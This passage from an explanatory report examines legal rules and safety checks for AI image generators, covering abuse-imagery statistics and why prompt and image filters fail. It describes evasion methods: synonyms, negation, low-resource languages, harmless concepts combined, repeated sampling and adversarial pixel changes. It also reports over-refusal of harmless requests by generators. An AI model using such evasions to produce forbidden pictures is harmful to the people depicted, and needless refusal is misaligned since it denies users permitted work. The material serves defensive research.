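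American federal law is narrower because the Constitution protects speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a purely synthetic picture is protected unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene synthetic depictions. Obscenity depends partly on a picture's context and its value as a work, so Mai and colleagues argue that nobody can determine it from the picture alone. An operator can avoid the problem by forbidding all such material, whether or not a court would find it obscene.

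These laws also make the safeguards difficult to test. Developers normally test a generator by trying to make the forbidden picture, but here the attempt could itself be a crime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the British government authorise organisations to run such tests, but the scheme is not yet operating. The United States has no equivalent. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors, but its table of results has no separate row for them.

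The best-known counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the illegal AI-generated images. The IWF adds that AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse material it handles.

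Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that analysts identified 6,310 such still images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than the roughly 4,500 they found in all of 2025.

But 2025 seems to have been a low year for stills. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that images and videos together rose 14 percent from 2024 to 2025. This implies about 7,000 in 2024, almost all of them stills. If the foundation used the same method in both years, the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025 while videos increased enormously. The 2026 figure is still high for half a year, but the change since 2024 is less steep than a comparison with 2025 suggests. All these figures depend on how much material analysts search for and find, so they cannot show how much exists.

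Children's own reports are another source of evidence. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) covers Report Remove, a British service that helps young people get pictures taken down. In 420 reports from the first half of 2026, the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports involved illegal imagery. The figures rely on the child's belief that a picture was fake, and they include pictures altered with ordinary editing software.

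Surveys of American teenagers give much less consistent results. Common Sense Media's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17, in which nearly one in five had made AI-generated sexual imagery or knew someone who had. In a study reported by The Jerusalem Post, Chad Steel of George Mason University and colleagues surveyed 557 teenagers in the same age group, and 55.3 percent said they had made at least one "nudified" image. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, since the second figure could include pictures that teenagers made of themselves. Until researchers explain the rest, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate among all American teenagers.

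### Laws on the tools

Lawmakers have also begun to forbid some of the tools, and whether these laws could affect the operator of a jailbroken generator depends on their wording. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers programs and services made with the intention of creating child sexual abuse material, and it has a similar offence for generators of non-consensual intimate pictures. The first offence does not cover a program that is merely capable of producing abuse material, so OpenAI would not be guilty of it just because a user got past ChatGPT's checks. The user could still be guilty of making the picture.

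The Texas and Tennessee laws also depend on what the tool is for. Minnesota instead forbids anyone who controls a website, program or service from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person. Because this rule depends on what the service does, it could apply to a general-purpose picture editor whose checks failed. The law exempts services that require substantial artistic or technical skill from the user, which presumably protects makers of traditional editing software.

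The European Union has added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to its AI rules, and the prohibitions apply from December 2, 2026. Separately, the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called in March for the EU to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in all its forms, through laws that legislators were then negotiating. The IWF called for EU action again in October, when it published its half-year figures.

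### Violence, self-harm and hate

Most bans on graphic violence come from company policy. A picture of an invented battlefield casualty mainly harms people who see it without wanting to. A picture of a real person dead or injured can also distress that person or their family, and may mislead the public about what happened to them.

The person most at risk from a self-harm picture may be the user who asks for it. A refusal may protect a vulnerable user, but a health worker might need to show an injury in teaching material. In 2023 Britain made it an offence to encourage or assist serious self-harm, which could cover sharing some pictures. Company policy would usually govern a private request to a generator.

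Hateful pictures harm the group they demean, and extremist ones can also help an organisation recruit. Laws on such pictures vary widely between countries. Germany restricts the public use of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art, while the American constitution protects most hateful expression. An operator that serves both cannot simply adopt one country's law as its policy. OpenAI's exception for critical or educational settings is closer to the German approach.

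A classifier can learn to find a symbol such as a swastika because the symbol occupies a single part of the picture. Other hateful pictures contain no forbidden object. They insult a group of people by showing them beside something that would be harmless elsewhere, and a viewer has to know the stereotype to see the insult. Human annotators often disagree about such pictures, which makes it hard to train a classifier to recognise them.

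### Deceptive scenes

Political fakes also often get their meaning from a combination of elements. A photorealistic picture of a mayor accepting a bribe might contain the mayor, a property developer, a restaurant table and an envelope of banknotes. None of these is objectionable, so a check for forbidden objects would find nothing. The accusation comes from how they are arranged, and whether the picture deceives anyone also depends on whether the event took place and on the caption someone adds later. Researchers who tested generators with political pictures had the same difficulty.

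Readable lettering allows more ways to combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. A photograph of a polling station is harmless, and so is the word "closed", but a picture of the polling station with a "closed" sign could keep voters at home. Detecting this would require reading the sign and recognizing what it implies about the building.

A fake picture of a mayor harms the mayor and the voters who believe it. OpenAI warns that Images 2.5 is realistic enough to make deepfakes of people, places and events more convincing if safeguards fail, and its usage policies forbid such deceptive pictures. A fake picture of a flood or an explosion can cause panic even if it shows no particular person. Defamation law may help the mayor, and several American states restrict deceptive AI-generated material about candidates around elections. Where these laws don't apply, a political fake is often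 legal, and the operator's policy may be the only rule against it.

### Protected characters and artists' styles

Copyright protects a distinctive character but generally not an artist's style. A generated picture of Darth Vader may infringe Disney's rights, while a new landscape in the style of a living painter usually doesn't infringe copyright. OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists therefore goes further than the law requires. Painters could still lose commissions to such imitations, which helps explain why artists have wanted the rule.

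Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September. The studios allege that Midjourney trained its models on their works without permission and that its generator reproduces their characters for paying customers. Midjourney has defended its training as fair use, an exception in American copyright law.

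The studios' complaint is largely about Midjourney's lack of a restriction. A customer who asks for Darth Vader by name and gets a picture of him has not jailbroken Midjourney, even if a court finds that the picture infringes copyright. An operator that loses a copyright case might see more jailbreaks, because it would then have more restrictions for users to defeat.

### Instructions drawn as pictures

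A generator that can render legible text and diagrams can also draw instructions for making something dangerous. A reader who follows them might harm other people, or be harmed if the procedure goes wrong. Some countries make it a crime to possess certain instructions, but in many cases the company's policy is the main restriction.

OpenAI tested what Images 2.5 could contribute by adapting questions it already used for language models. It told the generator to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's High level in biology or cybersecurity. As a precaution, the company still applies the biological safeguards for a High model, including a biological policy adapted for images, which the monitor enforces. OpenAI reports that the monitor's recall (the share of violating pictures it catches) and precision (the share of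 flagged pictures that are violations) are about the same here as for its checks on text, but it doesn't publish either figure.

Grading the answer makes sense for instructions because a dangerous diagram causes harm only when someone understands it and acts on it, and one with the wrong quantities is of little use to someone planning an attack. An intimate picture of a real person harms the victim when someone makes or shares it, whatever its viewers do next. It can do this even if it is badly drawn, as long as people can recognise the person.

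This difference affects what safeguards have to measure, because a test of a model's dangerous knowledge would miss harm to the person depicted. Qiwei (2026), a position paper on intimate imagery, urges AI safety researchers to include this harm in their threat models, which describe who might be hurt and how. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, gives a practical reason to do so. Restrictions based on who the user is cannot protect someone who never uses the product, so safeguards also have to account for the people in the picture.

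Political fakes come somewhere between the two. A picture that everyone knows is false can humiliate the mayor, but it affects the election only if voters believe it. A crude picture may be enough for humiliation, whereas affecting the election depends on realism and on how far the picture spreads.

### How many of the pictures come from jailbreaks

None of these counts shows how many pictures came from jailbroken services. The IWF counts what its analysts find, and the surveys ask people what they did or suffered. Mai and colleagues note that people who share AI-generated abuse rarely disclose how they made it, so an investigator often has only the picture as evidence. Grok also produced millions of sexualised pictures when most of its users didn't need a bypass.

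Many people make fake nude pictures of real people with tools built for the purpose. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* identified phone apps that can do this. An analytics firm estimated that these apps had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned more than $122 million. The downloads do not show how many people used an app to undress someone, but those who did would have had little need to jailbreak it. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools on Facebook and Instagram, aimed at British users between April and July 2025, although Meta had committed to stopping such advertising. Searches in Apple's and Google's app stores still turned up nudify apps in March 2026, but by June the same searches did not.

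Open-weight models account for another unknown share. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 add-on files on public platforms that adapt these models to make non-consensual images of particular people. Better checks at OpenAI or Midjourney would have little effect on people who already use these files, and might lead more people to try the files.

Investigators could check a large collection of illegal pictures for watermarks to estimate what share came from services that add them. The estimate would be too low if people had removed the marks. OpenAI now adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to pictures made through ChatGPT and its API. For open-weight models, Mai and colleagues report that research is mixed on whether a watermark survives further training.

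## Why a prompt can pass the checks and still yield a forbidden picture

On a hosted service, a prompt check has to decide before there is any picture to inspect. Let p be a prompt. The check c(p) returns "allow" or "block". If it allows the prompt, the generator draws a picture G(p), and an ideal judge J, who applies the operator's policy without error, classes the picture as acceptable or violating. The check's failures are the prompts in the set

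F = { p : c(p) = allow and J(G(p)) = violating }

A check can also make the opposite error, over-refusal, by blocking a prompt that would have produced an allowed picture. A perfect check would have to predict, from the text alone, what the generator will draw and whether the judge will classify it as forbidden.

Suppose a magazine for bird owners runs an image generator and forbids pictures of cats. The staff can easily recognise a cat in a picture, but their prompt check has to predict from the words alone whether one will appear. Adding an image check helps, because it inspects the finished picture. But it also makes errors, and a cat reaches the reader whenever both checks miss it.

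### Words and meanings

The magazine begins with a list of blocked words that includes "cat". The list blocks "a cat on a windowsill" but lets "a kitten on a windowsill" through. The generator's text encoder gives the two prompts similar embeddings, so the generator draws a young cat. Adding "kitten" to the list would block that prompt, but there are more ways to refer to a cat than anyone can list.

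The usual repair is to compare meanings. If e is the text encoder, the check can block a prompt when

cos(e(p), e("a cat")) > τ

where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. "A puppy on a windowsill" also has an embedding fairly close to that of "a cat", so a threshold low enough to catch roundabout descriptions of cats will block some puppies too. A classifier or a language model can separate cats from puppies more precisely, but the operator still has to decide how to treat doubtful prompts.

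Testers who send only forbidden requests can easily overlook over-refusal, the rejection of harmless prompts. The benchmark *OVERT* (2025) therefore contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, in nine categories, alongside 1,785 harmful ones. *OVERT* found that over-refusal was widespread among the leading generators it covered.

### What response times revealed about DALL-E

OpenAI had published little about the checks on DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, so Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (*Exposing the Guardrails*, 2025) tried to infer them from outside, mainly by timing refusals. A refusal from a word list comes almost immediately, whereas one from an image check comes only after the generator has spent several seconds making the picture.

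DALL-E 2 rejected each of 25 chosen words, including the names of political leaders, within a quarter of a second. It also rejected misspelt versions of them, but more slowly. The fast refusals suggested a word list, and the slower ones a second check that caught misspellings, perhaps by comparing embeddings. With DALL-E 3, most refusals arrived within five seconds. A small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a successful picture, which suggested that the system also checked pictures after generating them.

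ChatGPT's website also sent users' browsers more information about the process than it displayed, a flaw the researchers reported to OpenAI. They concluded that DALL-E 3 could stop a request at four points: when a language model rewrote the prompt, when a filter inspected the rewritten text, after the text encoder produced an embedding, and after the generator finished the picture. The timings are better evidence for the order of the checks than for how each one worked. To explain how the checks worked, Villa and colleagues relied partly on earlier research and OpenAI's system cards.

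They also sent the same 84 adversarial prompts to both generators. Both accepted 47 and both rejected 18. The generators disagreed on the other 19, of which 11 got past only DALL-E 2 and eight got past only DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3's checks were therefore not just DALL-E 2's checks with more added. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because DALL-E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the identical text. But in a second comparison, DALL-E 2 refused 23 of 100 rewritten prompts from which DALL-E 3 had already produced pictures.

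Three of the paper's six countermeasures would give outsiders fewer clues. OpenAI could delay refusals, hide the rewritten prompts, and send the browser only what the interface needs. Villa and colleagues propose drawing each delay from the measured distribution of successful response times, so that a refusal takes as long as a picture. Simple random delays wouldn't be enough, because anyone could average them out over many requests. With the proposed delays, users whose harmless prompts were blocked would wait longer to find out.

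Hiding information makes the prompts in F harder to find but doesn't remove any of them. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own criticism that secrecy about safeguards keeps outside researchers from helping to improve them.

### Two readings of one prompt

The magazine now replaces its word list with a language model. A reader allergic to cats asks for "a living room without a cat", and the model correctly allows the request. The text encoder then gives the prompt an embedding close to that of "a living room with a cat", and a cat appears in the picture. The language model interpreted the prompt correctly, but to block the picture it needed to predict that the generator would draw a cat anyway.

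Villa and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in DALL-E 3. To see why it happened, they used a public version of CLIP to compare two sentences that differed only in a negation. The embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.96, although the sentences had opposite meanings. CLIP learned from captions, which seldom mention what is missing from a picture.

Rewriting the prompt can fix this. If the language model turns the request into "a tidy living room with an empty sofa", the text encoder never receives the word "cat". This works only if the rewriting model leaves out the forbidden element, which DALL-E 3's did not always do. OpenAI's later monitor inspects all the text that reaches the image tool, which should catch some of the forbidden elements that a rewriting model leaves in.

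Rewriting can also tone down a prompt that asks for something upsetting. Villa and colleagues measured this with OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate service that scores a text for 11 kinds of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector and compared its length before and after rewriting. Across 33 English prompts that DALL-E 3 accepted, the length fell by a mean of 64 percent and a median of 84 percent.

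Those figures apply to the wording, and the picture may change much less. One prompt described a photograph of a starving child with broken bones. The rewritten version described a sad, malnourished young person with visible fractures, in a scene meant to inspire empathy. It scored almost 98 percent lower, but the injuries and hunger were still there. Rewriting can also remove something a user legitimately wanted, as happened with the protest scenes that Pilipets and Geboers studied.

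A generator built into the chat model, such as GPT-4o's, should have less trouble with mismatched readings because the same model interprets the conversation and makes the picture. But any separate check may still interpret a sentence differently than the model does.

### Uneven coverage of languages

A prompt check that works well in English may work badly in a language with little text online. Developers have less material to train it on, and they have tended to do their safety training in English. A forbidden request can then pass the check if the generator, or the language model that rewrites its prompts, handles the language better than the check does. If the magazine's generator can draw from Finnish prompts but its check covers only English, a Finnish reader can ask for a cat outright.

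Villa and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 with 3,402 prompts, made by combining 42 adversarial prompts with 27 languages and three opening phrases. Acceptance rates were much higher than in English for some languages with little online text, but not for others. A model that misunderstands a request may accept it and draw something harmless, so the researchers also ran the pictures through an automatic classifier. It found more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures in one language as in English.

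They recommend translating prompts into a well-covered language before checking them. The check then depends on the translation, which is likely to be weakest in the same poorly covered languages. The generator should also receive the translated text. Otherwise, the check and the generator again work from different versions of the prompt.

In November 2025, Choi, Seo and colleagues found that ChatGPT blocked all 240 of their plain English prompts for misleading pictures of public figures (*PC2*, 2026). Disguised versions of the prompts succeeded 68 to 86 percent of the time across three of ChatGPT's models. Adding checks on both text and pictures cut the highest rate to 11 percent.

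Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that translating every prompt into the language most closely connected with its subject, as a defense, still let about 14 to 18 percent of attempts succeed. A strict instruction to the system stopped every attempt but also blocked ordinary political requests, and in some cases the system rejected all the harmless prompts in the test. An operator that wants to serve newspapers and teachers would be unlikely to accept so many refusals.

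### Harmless parts with a forbidden whole

The bird magazine also forbids pictures that suggest a cat has killed a bird. A reader asks for an open, empty cage with feathers on the floor and a line of muddy paw prints. As in the fake picture of a mayor accepting a bribe, no single object conveys the forbidden meaning.

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as a set of concepts that are each acceptable alone but make an unacceptable picture when combined. For example, a syringe and some white powder together suggest drug use. The researchers collected 51 such pairs in six categories, wrote about 20,000 prompts, and tested 13 generators.

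A picture counted as a violation only if it contained both concepts and conveyed the harmful meaning. FLUX.1, a generator made by Black Forest Labs, drew both concepts in 99.35 percent of cases, and only 0.93 percent of those pictures lacked the harmful meaning. Overall, 1.57 percent of its pictures were not violations, and about two fifths of those lacked one or both concepts. Generators that followed instructions less well tended to look safer, partly because they left things out.

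The result is a warning about progress in image generation, since developers try to make generators follow instructions. It is weaker evidence of how often people break an operator's rules. A picture of a syringe beside white powder might illustrate an article on medicine, and a company could reasonably allow it. The prompts were also ordinary descriptions, so not every resulting picture would count as a jailbreak.

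An operator can train a detector on known combinations of concepts, but there are too many combinations to cover. A vocabulary of 10,000 visual concepts contains almost 50 million pairs, and combinations of three or four add many more. When Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on some of their pairs, the detectors did worse on pairs left out of the training data. The researchers also found that existing safety filters missed many of the pictures.

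A more promising fix is a monitor that reasons about the whole scene, such as the multimodal model OpenAI uses. It could in principle connect the cage, the feathers and the paw prints even if the combination is new. It would still have to account for what the combination means to viewers, which varies between cultures and changes with the news. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for combinations, so it is unclear how well its monitor handles them.

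An animation can be unacceptable as a whole even if each frame is acceptable. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), ChatGPT users can now edit individual frames of an animation. A check on the edited frame alone could miss how the edit changes the meaning of the whole sequence.

### Different pictures from the same prompt

Image generation usually involves chance, so a prompt has a probability q of producing a violating picture, rather than a fixed result. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one violation in k draws is

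1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose "a cosy living room" produces a cat 5 percent of the time. The magazine's staff could easily try it once, find no cat and approve it. A reader who generates ten pictures from the same prompt has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one cat.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten pictures for each prompt in a collection of risky prompts. Automatic classifiers judged 24.74 percent of the pictures from FLUX.1 Dev, an open-weight model, to be unsafe, but 53.97 percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. If every prompt had the same 24.74 percent chance of producing an unsafe picture each time, about 94 percent of them would have produced at least one, so the risk was evidently concentrated in some of the prompts.

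A check can also give different results for the same prompt. Villa and colleagues attribute DALL-E 3's inconsistent refusals to the language model that rewrote the prompts, since such models choose their words partly at random. They suggest storing rejected prompts and automatically refusing them if someone sends them again, but only for a limited time so that a mistaken rejection isn't permanent. This is a simple way to stop exact repeats, but a prompt with one word changed would not match the stored one.

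Inspecting every picture handles variation between pictures better, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that a forbidden one gets through. If 5 percent of attempts produce a cat and the image check misses one cat in ten, a cat gets through in 0.5 percent of attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one cat gets through rises to 39 percent. Limiting attempts can therefore protect the magazine even if neither check improves.

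Operators can also look for suspicious patterns across requests. Villa and colleagues point out that some automated attacks send long runs of very similar prompts, with refusals and successes alternating. But an attacker can spread the requests across several accounts, and an illustrator who keeps revising a harmless picture may produce a similar pattern. Monitoring users this closely also raises privacy concerns.

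### What image checks miss

An image check examines the picture itself instead of predicting it from the prompt, but it can still miss forbidden content. If the magazine's classifier was trained on photographs in which a cat fills most of the frame, it could miss a ginger cat asleep among ginger cushions, even though a person would soon notice it.

Changes in the surroundings measurably affect whether classifiers detect nude and sexual content. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a set of 36,000 artificial pictures and found that the classifiers they tested missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of such content.

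Training a classifier on the pictures it missed should help it catch similar ones, but doesn't guarantee that it will catch forbidden pictures in unfamiliar settings. The developer also needs to include harmless pictures with similar backgrounds, or the classifier may learn to block pictures because they contain cushions.

Sometimes a forbidden picture gets through because the check was never designed to detect that kind of content. Villa and colleagues cite earlier research that found Stable Diffusion's filter looked mainly for sexual content and often let violent or disturbing pictures through. Extending such a check takes new examples and a clear rule about what to block.

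Other violations are hard for most people to recognise. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found that a few were accurate enough to be potentially useful. A monitor for such pictures has to judge whether the information in a diagram is correct, and general skill at recognising objects is little help with that. OpenAI built a set of 772 pictures to test its monitor on this task.

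A check that receives the prompt along with the picture has more information. For example, the prompt may show that an ambiguous shape on a sofa is supposed to be a cat. But users write the prompts, so a false description could also cause the check to pass a picture that breaks the rules.

### Removing and steering concepts

The magazine could try to make its generator unable to draw cats instead of catching them after they are drawn. In concept removal, also called erasure, a developer trains an existing model further so that a word such as "cat" no longer leads to a picture of one. One method trains a diffusion model to make the same noise estimate for "a cat on a sofa" as for "a sofa". Concept removal needs no external check, which makes it attractive for open-weight models, but someone with the parameters can train the concept back in.

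Concepts overlap inside a model, so removing cats may make it worse at drawing lynxes. The model may also still draw something very like a cat from a description the developer did not cover, because it can still draw fur, whiskers and pointed ears. Forbidden combinations are even harder to remove. To prevent the scene with the empty cage, the magazine would have to remove cages, feathers or paw prints, which its readers have good reasons to want. Zhang and colleagues found that erasure gave only local protection against their combinations and could make the generator worse at drawing harmless concepts.

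Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while making a picture, without changing its parameters. Xue and colleagues developed a steering method for diffusion transformers, the type of network used in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. For each pair of safe and harmful prompts, they subtract the harmful prompt's activations from the safe prompt's. The difference indicates a direction from harmful towards safe.

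They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using only a few active features. Its encoder E turns a into a list of features, and its decoder D reconstructs a from that list. Training minimises

|a − D(E(a))|² + λ|E(a)|₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. When the generator later makes a picture, the method moves its activations either towards the safer pattern or away from features associated with harm.

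Where to intervene matters because a harmful idea may not yet have much connection with the picture near the text encoder, while near the end it is mixed up with details of texture and layout. The researchers therefore score several positions and choose one where the intervention should stay reliable when the type of harm changes. To adapt to a new type, they keep the encoder unchanged and retrain only the decoder on a few examples.

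On FLUX.1 Dev, steering reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 24.74 to 11.51 percent. The share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture in ten tries fell proportionally less, from 53.97 to 38.01 percent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the two measures fell from 45.71 to 25.69 percent and from 77.79 to 55.36 percent. These reductions are useful, but a user who generates ten pictures per prompt could still get an unsafe one from many of the prompts.

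Xue and colleagues also adapted four older erasure and steering methods to these models. On FLUX.1 Dev, three of them increased the share of prompts that produced an unsafe picture, and the fourth lowered it by only 0.16 percentage points. Most did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Adapting the methods may have weakened them, so the comparison does not prove that they work badly on the networks they were designed for.

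On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an older method called SAeUron cut the share of unsafe pictures from 45.71 to 39.64 percent but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one from 77.79 to 84.11 percent. A single picture would therefore be less likely to be unsafe on average, but a user who kept generating pictures from each prompt would find more prompts that eventually produced an unsafe one.

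### The arithmetic of layers

Since every check has gaps, operators use several. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same things. For two checks A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose the magazine's prompt check and image check each miss 10 percent of the requests that lead to cats. If their misses are independent, the image check misses 10 percent of what the prompt check missed, and 1 percent of the requests get through. If the image check misses half of what the prompt check missed, 5 percent get through. Measuring each check separately would give 10 percent in both cases, so the magazine couldn't tell from those measurements which case it was in.

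OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 allow the same calculation with real checks. The table covers only pictures that the automated grader classified as violations.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the image check | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by the prompt check | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Expected to escape both, if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
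| Escaped both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, somewhat more pictures passed both checks than would have if the two checks' misses had been independent. The prompt check missed 31 percent of the pictures that the image check missed, compared with 22.8 percent of all violating pictures. In thinking mode, the misses were almost independent, but each check was much less effective.

A likely reason is that thinking mode changed which violations were left for the checks to catch. Its safety training presumably worked best on obvious violations, so the remaining ones would have been subtler and harder for the checks to catch too. Violations that escaped both checks, and so would have reached users, made up 0.87 percent of all pictures generated in standard mode and 0.84 percent in thinking mode, even though thinking mode produced far fewer violations overall.

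The true overlap could be larger than these figures show. The grader was an AI model, and if it shares a weakness with the checks, the table omits violating pictures that all of them missed. Human reviewers could look for such pictures among those the grader marked as safe.

The average miss rate over a fixed set of prompts is also a poor guide to how often a person who adapts will succeed, because someone who finds a prompt that escapes both checks can send it again. OpenAI can block the prompt once it learns of it, but Mindgard found that small changes to the wording still worked after such a fix.

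Layered checks help most when they fail for different reasons. A prompt check and an image check built on the same language model may both fail on a language or cultural reference that the model handles poorly, whereas a face matcher or a limit on attempts is likely to have other weaknesses. Villa and colleagues recommend that a company use the same checks for all its generators, so that an old product doesn't remain an easy target. This would give DALL-E 2 newer checks, but a prompt that got past them might then work on every generator the company runs.

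## What changes when pictures are part of the input or carry text

Suppose the bird magazine now lets readers upload photographs of their pets and ask for changes. In a request such as "put him on the other perch", "him" could be a parrot or a cat, so the prompt check, however good, can no longer predict the result from the words alone.

An image generator's visual attack surface is every place where it reads or writes pixels. A check that covers only the prompt's text misses something at each of these places.

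| Where the pixels are | What a text-only check misses |
|---|---|
| Uploaded photograph | The people, objects and setting that the request will change |
| Region marked for editing | Which part of the picture the request refers to |
| Sketch | Shapes and positions that the prompt need not describe |
| Pictures from earlier turns | What the latest request builds on |
| Writing inside an uploaded picture | Words that never appear in the prompt |
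| Writing inside the finished picture | Words that the generator composes itself |

In its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, OpenAI listed three capabilities that brought new risks: transforming uploaded pictures, photorealism, and following detailed instructions, including instructions to render text. It warned that a user could, for example, alter a photograph in a way that harms the person in it.

At launch, OpenAI banned editing photorealistic pictures of children but did not ban generating pictures of invented children. The prompt "Add a party hat" was therefore acceptable for some uploads and forbidden for others, so only a check that inspected the upload could apply the rule.

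OpenAI's published tests don't isolate the effect of uploads. Its 2025 test of everyday use consisted of written prompts, and its automated red-teaming combined conversations with and without uploaded pictures. Images 2.5 lets users start from a sketch, but OpenAI gives no separate results for sketches. Sketches could be difficult to check because a classifier trained on photographs may not recognise a rough outline of a cat, even if the generator can turn it into a realistic one. The image check could still catch the cat in the finished picture.

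### Pixels and words

Words come from a finite vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts, but a person can see the difference between any two of them.

A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, each typically between 0 and 255. Raising some of these numbers by one and lowering others produces a different file that looks the same to a person. The number of such variants has more than 1.4 million digits. Pixel values can therefore be changed almost continuously, in steps too small to notice, which is not possible with words.

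A simple model shows how such small changes can mislead a classifier. Suppose an image check multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s(x) = ∑ wᵢxᵢ

Changing each value by at most ε can move the score by as much as ε ∑ |wᵢ|. With three million weights, each with a magnitude of one millionth, changing every value by one in the most effective direction moves the score by 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.002. Ordinary camera noise would hardly affect this check, but an equally faint pattern chosen deliberately could make it classify a cat as a cushion. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like this when the changes are small.

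Finding the effective direction is easiest for someone who has the model's parameters. A user of a hosted service has to infer it from the service's responses, or hope that a pattern that works on a similar open-weight model also works there. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which altered pictures got past a model's safety training. Those studies mostly concern models that answer in writing, so they are weak evidence of how often altered pictures would get a commercial image generator to produce a forbidden image.

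The usual defence is to train the classifier on deliberately altered pictures. This helps most against the kinds of alteration used in training, but it can make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. An operator can also resize or compress each upload before checking it, which destroys many faint patterns but not those designed to survive such changes.

Checking the finished picture helps here too. The generator redraws much of the upload, which may remove a pattern that got the upload past the first check, and users of a hosted service can't retouch the result before the service checks it.

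### Judging the picture and the request together

The magazine also forbids pictures of birds being offered food poisonous to them. A reader uploads a photograph of her parrot beside an empty bowl and writes "fill the bowl with chocolates". The photograph and the request are each harmless on their own, but the resulting picture would break the rule because chocolate can kill a parrot.

If the magazine checks the photograph and the request separately, it can stop this edit only by always blocking one of them. Blocking the photograph would also prevent the reader from filling the bowl with seeds, and blocking the request would prevent another reader from adding chocolates to a picture of an empty kitchen.

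Giving the photograph and the request a risk score each, and blocking the edit when the sum exceeds a threshold τ, would solve this particular case. But it can't work in general. Suppose photograph A shows seeds beside the parrot and chocolates beside its owner, while photograph B shows the two bowls the other way round. Swapping their contents turns A into a forbidden picture and makes B safe. Brightening the photograph leaves A safe and B forbidden. To block the right edits, the scores would have to satisfy

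s(A) + s(swap) > τ and s(B) + s(brighten) > τ

To allow the other two edits, they would have to satisfy

s(A) + s(brighten) ≤ τ and s(B) + s(swap) ≤ τ

Adding the inequalities in each line shows that the same four scores would have to total both more than 2τ and at most 2τ, which is impossible. A reliable check has to work out what the edited picture would show.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how commercial editing services handle such combinations. They paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures, from 11 risk categories, with the same nine requests. Three requests were neutral, such as improving the quality. Three asked the service to hide or blur harmful content, and three asked it to add such content or make it more effective. Because the requests were the same for every picture, any difference in how the services responded to safe and unsafe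 pictures had to come from the pictures.

The table shows the percentage of edits each service blocked. GPT here means gpt-image-1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Gemini means Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Qwen is an editing service from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Request | Picture | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
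| Hide harmful content | Safe | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Hide harmful content | Unsafe | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Add or strengthen harmful content | Safe | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Add or strengthen harmful content | Unsafe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

Whether Gemini and GPT blocked an edit depended much more on the request than on the picture. When the request was harmful, a harmful picture made almost no difference. They also blocked about a fifth of requests to hide the harmful content in unsafe pictures, nearly the same share as for neutral requests. A service that judged the picture and the request together should have allowed most of those edits, since they would have made the picture safer.

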